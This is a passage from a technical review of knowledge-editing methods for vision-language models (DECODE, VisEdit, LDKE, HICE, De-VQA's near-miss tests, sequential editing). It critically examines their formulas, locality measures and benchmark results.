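A neuron with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5 adds 1 to the token's score. Fu and colleagues measure activations at the last token of the input and keep the 50, 100 or 1,000 neurons with the highest scores.

In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the text and picture sets was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The overlap between the picture and combined sets was about 0.93. So adding a picture to the named question replaced nearly all the top neurons, while then removing the name changed very few.

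Fu and colleagues conclude that vision-language models in general keep knowledge in separate pathways for each form of input, but their results for LLaVA and Qwen-VL support this less than their results for InstructBLIP. They describe the overlap in LLaVA as very low too, but in Qwen-VL it was around 0.3. InstructBLIP's picture neurons were in shallower layers than its text neurons, while LLaVA and Qwen-VL used mostly deep layers for all three forms.

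Even the InstructBLIP result has another explanation. The text question is the only one without a picture, so the top neurons may change because the input contains visual tokens rather than because the question identifies the rabbit differently. The combined question names the rabbit, as the text question does, but its top neurons match those of the picture question. Repeating the text question with a black image, as Zhang and colleagues did in MC-MKE, would help separate the two explanations.

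The score also can't show where a model stores a fact. Meng and colleagues' tracing suggested that text-only models retrieve facts at the last token of the subject's name, but the score covers only the last token of the whole input. A model could use the same neurons to retrieve a fact for two questions, then use different neurons to produce the answer. Fang and colleagues calculated neuron overlap differently, but their results also don't show whether shared neurons cause an edit to transfer.

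The paper's rabbit example raises further doubts. In InstructBLIP, the picture and combined forms of the question had the same top neuron, but the words that neuron promotes most include "golf", "hole" and "course", which have nothing to do with a country of origin. In LLaVA, the combined form instead had the same top neuron as the text form.

### DECODE's two-stage edit

DECODE selects the top 40 text neurons and top 40 picture neurons in LLaVA and Qwen-VL, or the top 20 of each in InstructBLIP. It gives each neuron a trainable offset $z_i$, which changes the neuron's output vector:

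$$\tilde w_i = w_i + z_i$$

Whenever the neuron is active, it now adds $a_i z_i$ to the hidden state on top of its usual output. One stage trains the offsets of the text neurons on the text question, and the other trains those of the picture neurons on the picture question. Everything else stays fixed during each stage. If $X^{(m)}$ is the question in form $m$ and $o^*$ is the new answer, each stage minimises

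$$L^{(m)} = -\log P_{\theta'}(o^* \mid X^{(m)}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid X^{(m)})\,\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid X^{(m)})\big)$$

The first term rewards the new answer. Fu and colleagues intend the second term to protect unrelated knowledge, but the printed formula applies it to the edited question, so it penalises the change the edit should make.

We can work out how much this would matter. Suppose the new answer is a single token whose probability is $p_0$ before the edit and $p$ afterwards. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

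$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{1}{\lambda p}$$

Fu and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.6$ for LLaVA. With that value and $p_0 = 0.001$, the loss is lowest at $p \approx 0.28$. But they stop training LLaVA early only when the first term falls below 0.3 for text or 0.7 for pictures, which correspond to $p \approx 0.74$ and $p \approx 0.50$. An edit that followed the printed formula would usually end with a probability well below both. DECODE's high scores therefore suggest that the researchers computed the second term on other questions.

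### What DECODE gained

The table compares DECODE with three other editors. FiNE also edits individual neurons, but it doesn't treat text and picture questions separately. Each cell shows reliability on text questions, reliability on combined questions, and text locality:

| Editor | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.2 / 99.4 / 32.1 | 99.7 / 100.0 / 21.1 | 98.2 / 98.8 / 0.7 |
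| SERAC | 28.1 / 99.6 / 100.0 | 26.6 / 99.6 / 100.0 | 27.8 / 99.8 / 96.2 |
| FiNE | 68.3 / 86.5 / 40.1 | 92.7 / 97.0 / 28.0 | 79.8 / 92.3 / 18.8 |
| DECODE | 96.3 / 91.7 / 46.1 | 94.5 / 91.1 / 54.3 | 92.7 / 97.6 / 68.5 |

Locality here is the cosine similarity between the model's outputs before and after the edit, not the percentage of answers that stayed the same. A score of 21.1 still suggests that fine-tuning changed LLaVA's unrelated answers a great deal. The new answer appeared in nearly all of LLaVA's text answers after fine-tuning, but the model may have given it to many other questions too.

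DECODE has the best average when Fu and colleagues combine reliability, generality and locality. On LLaVA, it averages 78.5, compared with 73.4 for fine-tuning. On InstructBLIP, the difference is only 1.4 points. DECODE doesn't lead on any one of these measures for LLaVA, where fine-tuning has higher reliability and SERAC has higher locality.

SERAC's low text scores are weak evidence for separate neurons, because SERAC doesn't edit any neurons in the original model. Fu and colleagues attribute the low scores to SERAC's scope classifier. FiNE is a better test, and on LLaVA it scored only about 4 points lower on text questions than on combined ones.

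The comparison also favours DECODE, which trains on the text question. Fu and colleagues describe the combined question as the training setting for the other editors, which apparently had to transfer the new answer to text without training on it. DECODE's 94.5% on LLaVA's text questions is therefore closer to ordinary reliability than to cross-modal transfer. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the model on both forms of the question. The main results also have no separate column for picture questions that leave out the name, although Fu and colleagues wrote such questions.

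Their "exact match" scores may include partial credit. In a smaller test of how many neurons to edit, which used 100 cases, the scores under the looser rule are all whole percentages. But the exact-match scores include values such as 65.17%, which 100 right-or-wrong answers can't produce.

### Transfer after one stage

The results after only one of DECODE's stages are a better test of transfer, because the model has been trained on only one form of the question. These are the reliability scores, in percent:

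| Model | Stages completed | Text question | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Text only | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA | Picture only | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| LLaVA | Text, then picture | 94.5 | 91.1 |
| InstructBLIP | Text only | 88.7 | 60.7 |
| InstructBLIP | Picture only | 86.7 | 84.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Picture, then text | 96.3 | 91.7 |

Editing InstructBLIP's picture neurons raised the text score to 86.7%, almost as high as the text stage did. The edit should have had little effect on text questions if the picture and text neurons worked separately. Some of the increase may be because the edited neurons promote the new answer too widely, since text locality was only 45.8 after the picture stage.

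The results for LLaVA support the separate-route explanation more strongly. The text stage alone scored only 25.8% on combined questions, even though these still name the subject. But the picture stage raised the text score from 65.9% to 94.5%, so the picture neurons also affect text answers.

Starting with the text stage gave the better average on LLaVA, while starting with the picture stage was better on InstructBLIP. Editing the text and picture sets in separate stages gave better averages than editing them together or editing only the combined set.

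Some of DECODE's failures show that a high contribution score may reveal little about a neuron's role. One edit concerned the fact that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler. The top text neuron promoted words such as "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so it seems to respond to the spelling of "warbler" rather than to anything about the bird. In other cases, the model couldn't identify the pictured bird well enough for DECODE to find relevant picture neurons.

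### Stored twice, or recognised too late?

Suppose a model can name a celebrity's spouse when given the celebrity's name but not when shown the celebrity's photograph. The model may store the fact in a part of the network that only text questions use. Or text and picture questions may share one store, but the model recognises the face too late in its processing to retrieve the fact. Studies of unedited models help to distinguish these explanations.

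Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built a dataset of 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos. They tested each model only on the subjects it could name from the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when the text named the subject and 27.6% when a picture showed it instead. The drop was 12.1 points for a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA and 4.3 points for Qwen2-VL. When asked for a celebrity's spouse or parent, the models often gave the celebrity's own name, as though they had stopped after identifying the person.

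Cohen and colleagues then looked for the layers where LLaVA uses the identity of the pictured subject. They ran the model on one picture, such as a photo of LeBron James, and at a chosen layer replaced the hidden states of its visual tokens with those from another picture, such as the Spotify logo. When they made the swap at layer 14 or earlier, LLaVA always named the subject of the second picture. When they made it at around layer 20, LLaVA switched to naming the subject of the first. The information that determines the answer therefore leaves the visual tokens mostly in the middle and later layers, so few layers remain for recalling a fact. This is hard to reconcile with Basu and colleagues' finding that most information from the picture reaches the question's words in the first attention layer.

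Late recognition is only part of the explanation. In another test, Cohen and colleagues froze the visual tokens from an early layer up to layer 20. A version of LLaVA with the SigLIP vision encoder could still name almost half of the subjects when the tokens were frozen from the start, so the vision encoder had already supplied enough information to identify many of them.

If late recognition were the whole problem, the gap between named and pictured subjects should shrink for the ones that the model can identify early. It was slightly larger instead:

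| Vision encoder in LLaVA-MORE | Drop, subjects identified early | Drop, subjects identified late |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 18.2 points | 15.4 points |
| SigLIP | 18.3 points | 17.0 points |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the visual tokens contain the identity, but that it doesn't reach the question's tokens soon enough. This would still be a timing problem, but the delay would be in passing the identity on rather than in recognising the picture.

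*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap. The seven models averaged 84.70% when the question named the subject and came with an uninformative image, but 42.05% when they had to rely on a picture. Part of the difference from Cohen and colleagues' results probably comes from how the questions were screened. Ashok and colleagues kept a question only if the model could identify the picture and answer correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also removed questions that the model could guess without knowing the subject. This screening ensures that the model has the knowledge, but it also selects questions that the model answers well when they contain the name.

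In their test with handwritten digits, the models solved 98.66% of sums written as text, such as "5 + 17 =". When the question was "the digit in the image + 17 =", accuracy fell to 31.28%, although the models could identify the digits. One explanation is that they can name the digit but have trouble using it in a further step. This is simpler than supposing that they store separate arithmetic for written and pictured fives, which seems unlikely.

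Ashok and colleagues also compared LLaVA's hidden states when it received only the picture with its states when it received both the picture and the name. The two were more alike when the model answered the picture question correctly than when it failed. We would expect this if successful picture questions end up on much the same route as questions that include the name. When the model failed, its confidence in its answer also tended to build up in later layers.

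Text-only models have a similar problem with two-step questions. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) fed hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, a method they call back-patching. The model could then often answer questions it had got wrong, presumably because the earlier layers could look up the second fact.

However, when Venhoff and colleagues tried back-patching on LLaVA with picture questions, it corrected only 13% of the wrong answers on average, while copying in the text backbone's early feed-forward outputs had corrected 35%. If timing were the only problem, returning LLaVA's own later picture states to its early layers should have helped more. Those states may be in a form that the early layers can't use. The text backbone's outputs may also already contain the recalled fact, so copying them could provide the answer without LLaVA looking it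 up.

These results support a shared store that many models reach late or in the wrong form better than two separate stores. This explanation would also fit EC-Bench's better results after image edits to earlier layers. But the tracing covers only a few models, and InstructBLIP's picture neurons are in shallow layers, which doesn't fit the idea that picture questions always use later layers.

Newer models may be limited mainly by how well they recognise what is in a picture. On the cultural items that Nikandrou and colleagues tested, increasing Qwen3-VL from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised its score for describing an item from its name by 21 points, but raised its score for recognising the item in a picture by less than 2 points.

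### VisEdit

Other editors start from the visual tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, first measured how much each layer of LLaVA-1.5 promotes the answer and found that deep layers contribute most. Next they added noise to one visual token at a time and compared the attention output at the last token before and after, $a$ and $\tilde a$:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\tilde a \cdot a}{\|\tilde a\|\,\|a\|}\right)$$

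A higher $C$ means the token had more influence. In the layers that contributed most to the answer, the most influential tokens were those covering the object in the question.

Their editor, VisEdit, leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a trained adapter before these layers. The adapter keeps the hidden states from the edit example, including its new answer, and uses them to calculate a correction $\dot h_n$ for each visual token in a new picture:

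$$\ddot h_n = h_n + c_n\,\dot h_n$$

The strength $c_n$ is between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues train a small network, which they call the influence mapper, to set it high for the parts of the picture that matter to the edit and low everywhere in unrelated pictures. In one example, an edit makes LLaVA say that a person on a skateboard is playing football. The edited model still relies on the area around the skateboard, but the adapter has changed what the tokens there represent.

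On MMEdit's questions, VisEdit had a reliability of 96.0% and an image locality of 94.1% on LLaVA, compared with 92.3% and 81.1% for MEND. Without the influence mapper, VisEdit's image locality fell to 83.8%. On BLIP-2, reliability was highest with VisEdit's adapter at layer 19 (98.8%) and fell to 86.2% at layer 30. We would expect a decline if the last few layers take little new information from the visual tokens, as Cohen and colleagues found in LLaVA.

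Chen and colleagues didn't test whether edits transfer to text, but VisEdit's can't, because a text-only question has no visual tokens for the adapter to change. As with connector edits, this limit guarantees the 100% text locality they report and makes VisEdit better suited to binding edits than to relational ones.

### How LDKE chooses its layers

LDKE, from Gu and colleagues, edits the language backbone's weights, so its edits could in principle reach text questions. It chooses the layers separately for each edit by checking how much each feed-forward layer raises the probability of the new answer in the unedited model:

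$$c_\ell = \log\frac{q_\ell}{p_\ell}$$

Here $p_\ell$ and $q_\ell$ are the probabilities of the new answer computed from the last token's hidden state just before and just after layer $\ell$. If a layer raises the probability from 1% to 3%, its score is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. LDKE edits the highest-scoring layers in the second half of the backbone, using a network adapted from MEND. Scoring the layers takes one run of the model, whereas causal tracing takes many.

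A high score shows that a layer already promotes the new answer, not that it stores the old fact. If the new answer is deliberately false, the layers that promote it may have little to do with how the model recalls the true one. Searching only the second half of the layers also excludes the early layers that models use to recall facts from a name.

Choosing layers this way brought a modest gain on in-scope questions about the edited picture. LDKE scored 76.3%, compared with 75.0% when Gu and colleagues chose layers by causal tracing and 70.9% when they always edited the last three. Out-of-scope questions showed no gain, as LDKE kept 19.7% of the answers and editing the last three layers kept 19.8%. Gu and colleagues label these as Gemma 3 results, but the scores for the last three layers are identical to MEND's on InternVL3.5 in the main comparison, so the label is probably wrong.

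LDKE's gains on further questions are clearer in VLKEB. For single edits, its portability was 45.2% on Gemma 3 and 18.6% on InternVL3.5, compared with 37.7% and 9.1% for MEND. Its image locality was above 99% on both models, but most of its scores fell to nearly zero after ten edits in a row.

Gu and colleagues didn't test transfer to text either, because their text-only questions all measure locality. A text question about the edited fact would also have to pass LDKE's similarity test before the edited weights could affect the answer. Their results show that the test accepts related questions about the same picture, but not whether it would accept a question that uses only the name.

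### DualEdit, UniKE and the meaning of "cross-modal"

Two other editors, DualEdit (2025) and UniKE (2024), are also meant to handle both forms of input. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* describes DualEdit as updating two branches under the control of a gate. Fu and colleagues group UniKE with VisEdit and object that such editors often rely on the assumption that an edit made with a picture and text will also hold when the question comes in only one form.

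A paper can also report "cross-modal" results without testing this assumption. The DualEdit paper found that 28.6% of LLaVA edits that succeeded on the original question failed on what it calls cross-modal variants. But it based that score on reworded questions and altered pictures, which test what this report calls text and image generality. An edit could pass both tests and still fail when the user gives only the name.

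## What else an edit changes

A locality score depends on which questions the researchers count as unrelated to the edit. Suppose an edit makes a model answer "black" instead of "green" to a question about the colour of a boy's shoes in a photograph. Any of these questions could test whether the edit has changed something else:

| Question | Picture | What it shares with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "What character did Matthew Perry play in Friends?" | None | Nothing |
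| "What position is the door in?" | A door | Only the format |
| "What color are the shoes of this boy?" | A boy in yellow shoes | The wording and the kind of subject |
| "What color is the boy's hat?" | The edited photograph | The picture |
| "What color are the boy's shoes?" | None | The exact wording |

MMEdit's locality questions resemble the first two. An edit that attached "black" to every question about shoes would pass both. VLKEB's image locality test is closer to the third, and SERAC scored below 5% on it. Nikandrou and colleagues also made their test harder by choosing locality pictures similar to the edit. Other near misses use the same question with a different subject, as in Fang and colleagues' stability test, or include the old entity's name in text, as in the test for identity confusion.

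### Answering from the words alone

*Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (November 2025) generates near misses automatically with a procedure called De-VQA. For each edit, the procedure collects four questions: the edited one, a similar one, an unrelated one about a picture, and an unrelated one with no picture. It then pairs each question in turn with the edited picture, the similar question's picture, the unrelated question's picture, and no picture.

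This gives 16 combinations. One is the edit itself and two are the standard locality tests. The researchers use seven of the other 13, which they group into three classes. "Consistent-image" tests use a similar question, a similar picture or both. "No-image" tests leave the picture out, and "random-image" tests pair a question with an unrelated picture.

The table shows pass rates, in percent, for single edits to BLIP-2 with MEND, before and after the researchers' correction. In the first seven rows, the model passes if it gives any answer except the edited one. In the last two, its answer has to stay the same.

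| Question | Picture | MMEdit: MEND | MMEdit: corrected | VLKEB: MEND | VLKEB: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Similar | 6.0 | 25.0 | 42.1 | 51.6 |
| Similar | Edited | 1.5 | 36.5 | 18.1 | 49.4 |
| Similar | Similar | 58.7 | 76.4 | 43.1 | 51.9 |
| Edited | None | 4.0 | 37.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Similar | None | 18.5 | 60.0 | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| Edited | Unrelated | 7.0 | 48.5 | 12.9 | 50.2 |
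| Unrelated | Edited | 68.5 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
| Unrelated | Its own | 95.6 | 80.5 | 75.2 | 72.2 |
| Unrelated | None | 99.2 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

On MMEdit's questions, MEND passes the two standard tests at least 95% of the time. But when the edited question comes with an unrelated picture, the model still gives the edited answer 93% of the time. The researchers call this transient blindness: the model answers from the text and neglects the picture.

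LiveEdit did worse, failing every no-image test on both BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. Yet *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LiveEdit scored 92.8% on the standard test of image locality with BLIP-2, even after 100 edits.

Some answers that De-VQA counts as failures may be correct. The procedure checks that the similar question has a different answer for its own picture, but it doesn't check what the right answer is after it swaps the pictures. In VLKEB, a similar question could be a rewording of "Who is the person in the picture?", and the edited answer would then be right for the edited picture. De-VQA would count that answer as a failure even though it would pass a text generality test.

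In the VLKEB results, when a model edited with MEND is shown no picture, it almost never gives the edited answer to the edited question but often gives it to a similar question. This is puzzling because we would expect the opposite if the model were answering from the wording.

### Tracing the effect

To find out which tokens influence an answer, the researchers start from the last token's final hidden state and work backwards. At each layer, they score the attention output $a$ by comparing it with the token's hidden state $h$:

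$$\text{score} = \frac{\|h-a\|}{\|h-h'\|+\|h-m\|+\|h-a\|} + \cos(h,a)$$

Here $h'$ is the token's state one layer earlier and $m$ is the feed-forward output. If the score passes a threshold, they add the tokens that received the most attention and repeat the process for each one. They then compare the total scores of image tokens and text tokens in each layer.

The formula is odd because its first term rises as the attention output gets further from the hidden state, although the paper describes it as a measure of closeness. The researchers did check the selected tokens by masking all the others. When they did this in the top four layers, the model kept at least 87% of its performance. When they did it in the top eight, BLIP-2 kept only 56% on MMEdit's questions.

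After a MEND edit, image tokens contributed less from about layer 29 onwards, where the researchers had made the edit. Below layer 20, contributions hardly changed. They also measured how much editing changed the model's output distributions. For a similar question with a similar picture, the change at image tokens was about 2% as large as the change at text tokens. With their correction, it was 22% as large on MiniGPT-4 and 37% on BLIP-2.

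"Blindness" may be too strong a word. The edited BLIP-2 kept 95.6% of its answers about unrelated pictures, so it could use pictures when the wording was different. MEND changed the last three layers, where the last token probably already holds most of the information it needs from the picture. The edit may override that information when the question resembles the one used in the edit. The researchers also did not test whether the effect fades while the edit stays in place, as "transient" might suggest.

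### The correction and its 17% gain

The researchers add a third term to MEND's training loss:

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{edit}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{loc}}^{M}$$

The new term, $L_{\text{loc}}^{M}$, penalises any change in the model's output on three kinds of input that resemble the edited example: the edited question with an unrelated picture, the edited question with no picture, and a similar question with its own picture. Training with this term therefore teaches MEND's editor network to make edits that don't produce the new answer merely because the question is the same or similar.

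The paper reports an average locality gain of 17% but doesn't state whether this is relative or in percentage points. Its detailed results fit percentage points, since the average score across all nine tests rose by 10.5 and 19.1 points on BLIP-2 and by 7.3 and 29.7 points on MiniGPT-4, a mean of 16.7 points. The relative gain would be at least 35%.

That average includes the two standard tests, which had little room to improve. On the seven near misses alone, the mean gain was 23 points. The correction trains the editor on three of these seven kinds of input, so gains on those were likely, but scores on the other four also rose by an average of 21.5 points. The editor seems to have learned something more general than the test format.

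The correction lowered reliability by up to 3.5 points and lowered BLIP-2's standard image locality from 95.6% to 80.5% on MMEdit's questions. Its effect on MiniGPT-4's image locality is unclear because the paper gives both 69.0% and 89.0% for the corrected editor on the same test.

### Right and wrong answers in the same dataset

In December 2024, Ma, Hong and colleagues objected in *ComprehendEdit* that locality tests used only questions distant from the edit. Their benchmark has 17,932 questions from five existing datasets, covering eight tasks such as counting objects, reading text and judging spatial relationships. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 had both answered these questions wrongly.

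They also proposed two measures that use other questions from the same dataset as the edit. Let $R$ be the questions the model answered correctly before the edit, and $W$ those it answered wrongly, leaving out the edited one. If $y'$ is the correct answer to question $x'$ about picture $i'$, the measures are

$$\mathrm{KPI} = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(i',x';\theta')=y'\} \qquad \mathrm{KGI} = \mathbb{E}_{W}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(i',x';\theta')=y'\}$$

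The Knowledge Preservation Index (KPI) is the share of a model's correct answers that stay correct after an edit. For example, a model that recognised a gorilla in one photograph should still do so after an edit corrects its answer for a photograph of a bird from "eagle" to "parrot". The Knowledge Generalization Index (KGI) is the share of the model's wrong answers that the edit also happens to correct, such as those about other animals it had misidentified. If a model had six right and four wrong answers, and the edit makes three of the six wrong and one of the four right, KPI is 50% and KGI is 25%.

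Testing every question after every edit would take too long, so Ma and colleagues test only the four questions most similar to the edited one and the four least similar, judged by picture or by wording. KPI is easier to interpret than KGI. A low KGI is not necessarily a fault, since correcting the name of a parrot shouldn't be expected to improve a model's counting of skyscrapers.

After a SERAC edit about the parrot, BLIP-2 answered "parrot" when asked to name the gorilla. MiniGPT-4 answered "monilla", which looks like a product of teacher forcing. The model probably began to write "monkey", and the scorer then supplied the start of "gorilla", which the model completed. KPI and KGI may therefore include some partial credit, as other scores in this field do.

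### How HICE chooses when to edit

Ma and colleagues' own editor, Hierarchical In-Context Editing (HICE), puts the new fact in the prompt, as IKE does, but first decides whether to use it. A pretrained text model converts each training question and its answer into a vector, and a fixed random matrix expands the vector to 10,000 numbers. If the rows of $F$ are these expanded vectors and $Y$ records which ones came from locality questions, the classifier's weights have an exact solution:

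$$W^* = (F^\top F + \lambda I)^{-1}F^\top Y$$

HICE also keeps a list of locality questions that are difficult for the classifier. If a user's question closely resembles one of these, or the classifier labels it as outside the domain, the original model answers without the edit. Otherwise, HICE adds the edit and 16 similar demonstrations to the prompt.

On MMEdit's questions with MiniGPT-4, HICE had a reliability of 93.2%, a text generality of 90.4% and an image locality of 81.6%. But its KPI was only 8.8% for questions chosen by picture similarity and 46.3% for those chosen by wording. Much of this is explained by the classifier's training, which teaches it to separate MMEdit's questions from those of other datasets but not to separate questions about parrots from questions about gorillas. It therefore counts a question about the gorilla as in-domain, and the model's prompt includes "parrot".

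The De-VQA researchers later tested HICE and reported 49.4% on each of the seven near misses, with both BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. They attribute this to classifier scores that cluster around 0.5. But such different inputs would be unlikely to produce exactly the same result 14 times, so the figure may reflect a fault in the test. HICE's classifier, like SERAC's, never receives the picture.

*ReasonEdit* (2026) uses the same idea as KPI, defining locality by whether the model still correctly answers questions it got right before the edit.

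### General ability on standard benchmarks

A broader check is to run standard vision-language benchmarks before and after editing. Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *MMKU-Bench* after teaching models more than 13,000 changed facts. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the second column giving the percentage of test questions to which the model gave the new answer. MME, MMBench and OCRBench test general perception and reading, MathVista tests mathematics with pictures, and POPE asks whether an object is present.

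| Method | New answer | MME | MMBench | OCRBench | MathVista | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | – | 1691.6 | 82.2 | 88.4 | 69.1 | 86.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38.4 | 393.9 | 30.3 | 64.0 | 47.4 | 61.8 |
| LoRA | 31.5 | 1153.7 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 42.6 | 81.8 |
| WISE | 5.9 | 1685.4 | 82.2 | 88.3 | 67.0 | 87.1 |

WISE preserved nearly everything but taught the model very little, and the old answer still appeared 45.7% of the time. Full fine-tuning taught the model more but cut its MME score by 77%. Some of the damage may affect the form of the answers rather than the model's understanding of pictures. LoRA, for example, cut the MMBench score to 9.1, while POPE fell by less than five points.

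MME fell less, to 1162.7, when the researchers fine-tuned the same model on new facts instead of changing ones it already knew. They suggest that changing a known fact causes more conflict inside the model. But the changed facts were also deliberately false, while the new ones were true, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

Li and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on parts of MME during a series of edits. After 100 edits with MEND, its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions about whether an object is present and how many there are. With AlphaEdit and their own editor, M-ORE, accuracy stayed close to the unedited model's.

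These results come from many edits, so they are a poor guide to the effect of one. A single edit could also do damage that barely changes the score on a general benchmark. If an edit made every answer about the colour of shoes wrong, and such questions made up 0.1% of the benchmark, the score could fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. General benchmarks can show whether an editor harms the whole model, but near misses are a better test of such narrow damage.

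### Spreading an edit and confining it

An edit has to reach a reworded question but not the same question about another picture. HICE shows the conflict clearly, because one threshold controls how readily it treats a question as outside the edit's domain. Raising the threshold makes HICE apply the edit more often:

| Threshold | Reliability | Text generality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 93.6 |
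| 0.80 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 84.8 |
| 0.85 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 71.1 |
| 0.90 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 57.8 |

Raising the threshold from the lowest value to the highest increases reliability by 10 points but reduces image locality by 36. Averaging the measures can hide this kind of trade-off. In Nikandrou and colleagues' tests, GRACE's average stayed flat as edits accumulated, but only because its high locality made up for its lack of generality.

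Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, describe a version of the problem for questions with several plausible answers. They found that two questions can have very similar hidden states but very different answers. Suppose 60% of people call a shirt in a photograph blue and 40% call it green. An editor should carry those proportions over to similarly ambiguous pictures, but not to a picture of a plainly green shirt.

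Their editor, SoftEdit, trains on a simple substitute for such near misses, so no one has to produce altered pictures. For each plausible answer, it adds a sentence stating that this answer is correct, repeats the question, and trains the edited model to give that answer. The model learns to follow clear evidence instead of repeating the 60/40 split. The method wouldn't help with an ordinary edit to a single certain answer, because the added sentence would only repeat the new answer.

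No editor has yet done well on the hard tests at both making the edit and leaving other answers unchanged. The corrected MEND kept reliability and generality above 95% on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, but it passed only 50% to 70% of the seven near misses on average. When Gu and colleagues tested MSCKE on newer models, the models kept almost all their answers about other pictures but few of their unrelated answers about the edited picture. *MMKE-Bench* (2025) compared five editors on three models and found none that did best on every measure.

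## Many edits in sequence

Most of the scores so far come from single edits, after which the researchers restore the original weights. A model in everyday use would keep each edit and go on collecting more. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts*, made up to 1,000 edits in a row and then tested all of them on the final model. The table shows reliability on LLaVA-1.5, in percent, where E-VQA is MMEdit's question task:

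| Editor | E-VQA, 1 edit | 10 edits | 1,000 edits | VLKEB, 1 edit | 10 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 93.9 | 90.6 | 71.4 | 94.3 | 88.1 | 68.1 |
| MEND | 91.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 92.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| SERAC | 89.3 | 88.1 | 85.6 | 89.8 | 81.6 | 60.9 |
| RECIPE | 91.4 | 90.2 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 83.9 | 62.0 |
| LEMoE | 93.6 | 92.0 | 30.8 | 94.9 | 91.6 | 68.0 |
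| LiveEdit | 94.3 | 93.8 | 92.9 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 92.2 |

RECIPE retrieves a learned prompt for each edit, and LEMoE adds small expert modules for each batch of edits. LiveEdit is the editor the paper introduces. MEND is among the best editors for single edits, but after ten edits it scored near zero on most measures, as did LDKE, which adapts MEND's network.

### Why edits that work singly fail together

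MEND trains a network to edit the original model's weights, and each edit moves the model further from the one the network was trained on. On LLaVA, the damage was general, and after ten edits the model kept only 2.1% of its answers to unrelated text questions. BLIP-2 kept 91.7% of its answers to such questions after 1,000 edits, but the edits failed. MEND's reliability was 15.8%, below the 20.6% that BLIP-2 scores with no edits (presumably through partial credit).

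Li and colleagues compared the weight changes from ten consecutive MEND edits to BLIP-2. The early edits mostly changed different weights, but the later ones kept changing the same small set in nearly the same direction. They conclude that new edits overwrite old ones in this shared "edit core". But MEND's editor network might produce similar updates for every edit when it works outside its training range. The repetition would then be a symptom of drift rather than a separate cause.

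Overwriting can happen without any drift. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a ROME-style edit gave the title of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, with key $(1, 0)$, the new output $(1, 2)$. Suppose we now edit a fact about another novel, whose key is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. The edited matrix gives this key the output $(0.6,\ 2)$, and we want $(0.6,\ 0)$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

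The new edit works, but the output for the first title is now $(1,\ 0.8)$. The first edit had added 2 to the second number, and the new edit removed 60% of that because the two keys have a cosine of 0.6.

We could protect the first edit by allowing only changes that don't affect its key. The matrix with rows $(1, 0)$ and $(2, -1.5)$ gives both titles the outputs we want. But it changes the bottom-right entry by 2.5, where the unprotected edit changed it by 1.6, so the outputs for other keys that depend on that entry change more. If the two keys had a cosine of 0.95, the same change in output would require changing an entry by 6.4.

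Editors that store facts outside the weights avoid both problems but can retrieve the wrong fact. As the number of edits rose from 1 to 1,000, SERAC and RECIPE lost about 4 points of reliability on E-VQA but about 30 on VLKEB. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to edits with similar wording but different pictures. VLKEB's questions are about what a picture shows, so many of them are nearly the same. If ten stored edits all begin with "Who is the person in the picture?", an editor that compares only the text has a one-in-ten chance of finding the right one.

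### VLKEB's sequential test

Huang and colleagues built a test of consecutive edits into VLKEB. *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing* repeats it with two newer editors, M-ORE and ScopeEdit, which both change the model's weights. Each cell shows LLaVA-1.5's score after 1 edit and after 100, in percent:

| Editor | Reliability | Text generality | Image generality | Image locality | Portability |
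|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language part | 99.9 / 72.3 | 99.3 / 65.9 | 99.8 / 68.3 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 30.7 / 28.9 |
| Fine-tuning, vision part | 100.0 / 69.6 | 99.0 / 67.3 | 98.8 / 66.7 | 19.9 / 2.5 | 55.5 / 45.9 |
| SERAC | 98.6 / 98.6 | 97.5 / 70.3 | 98.6 / 98.6 | 1.9 / 1.9 | 41.5 / 41.1 |
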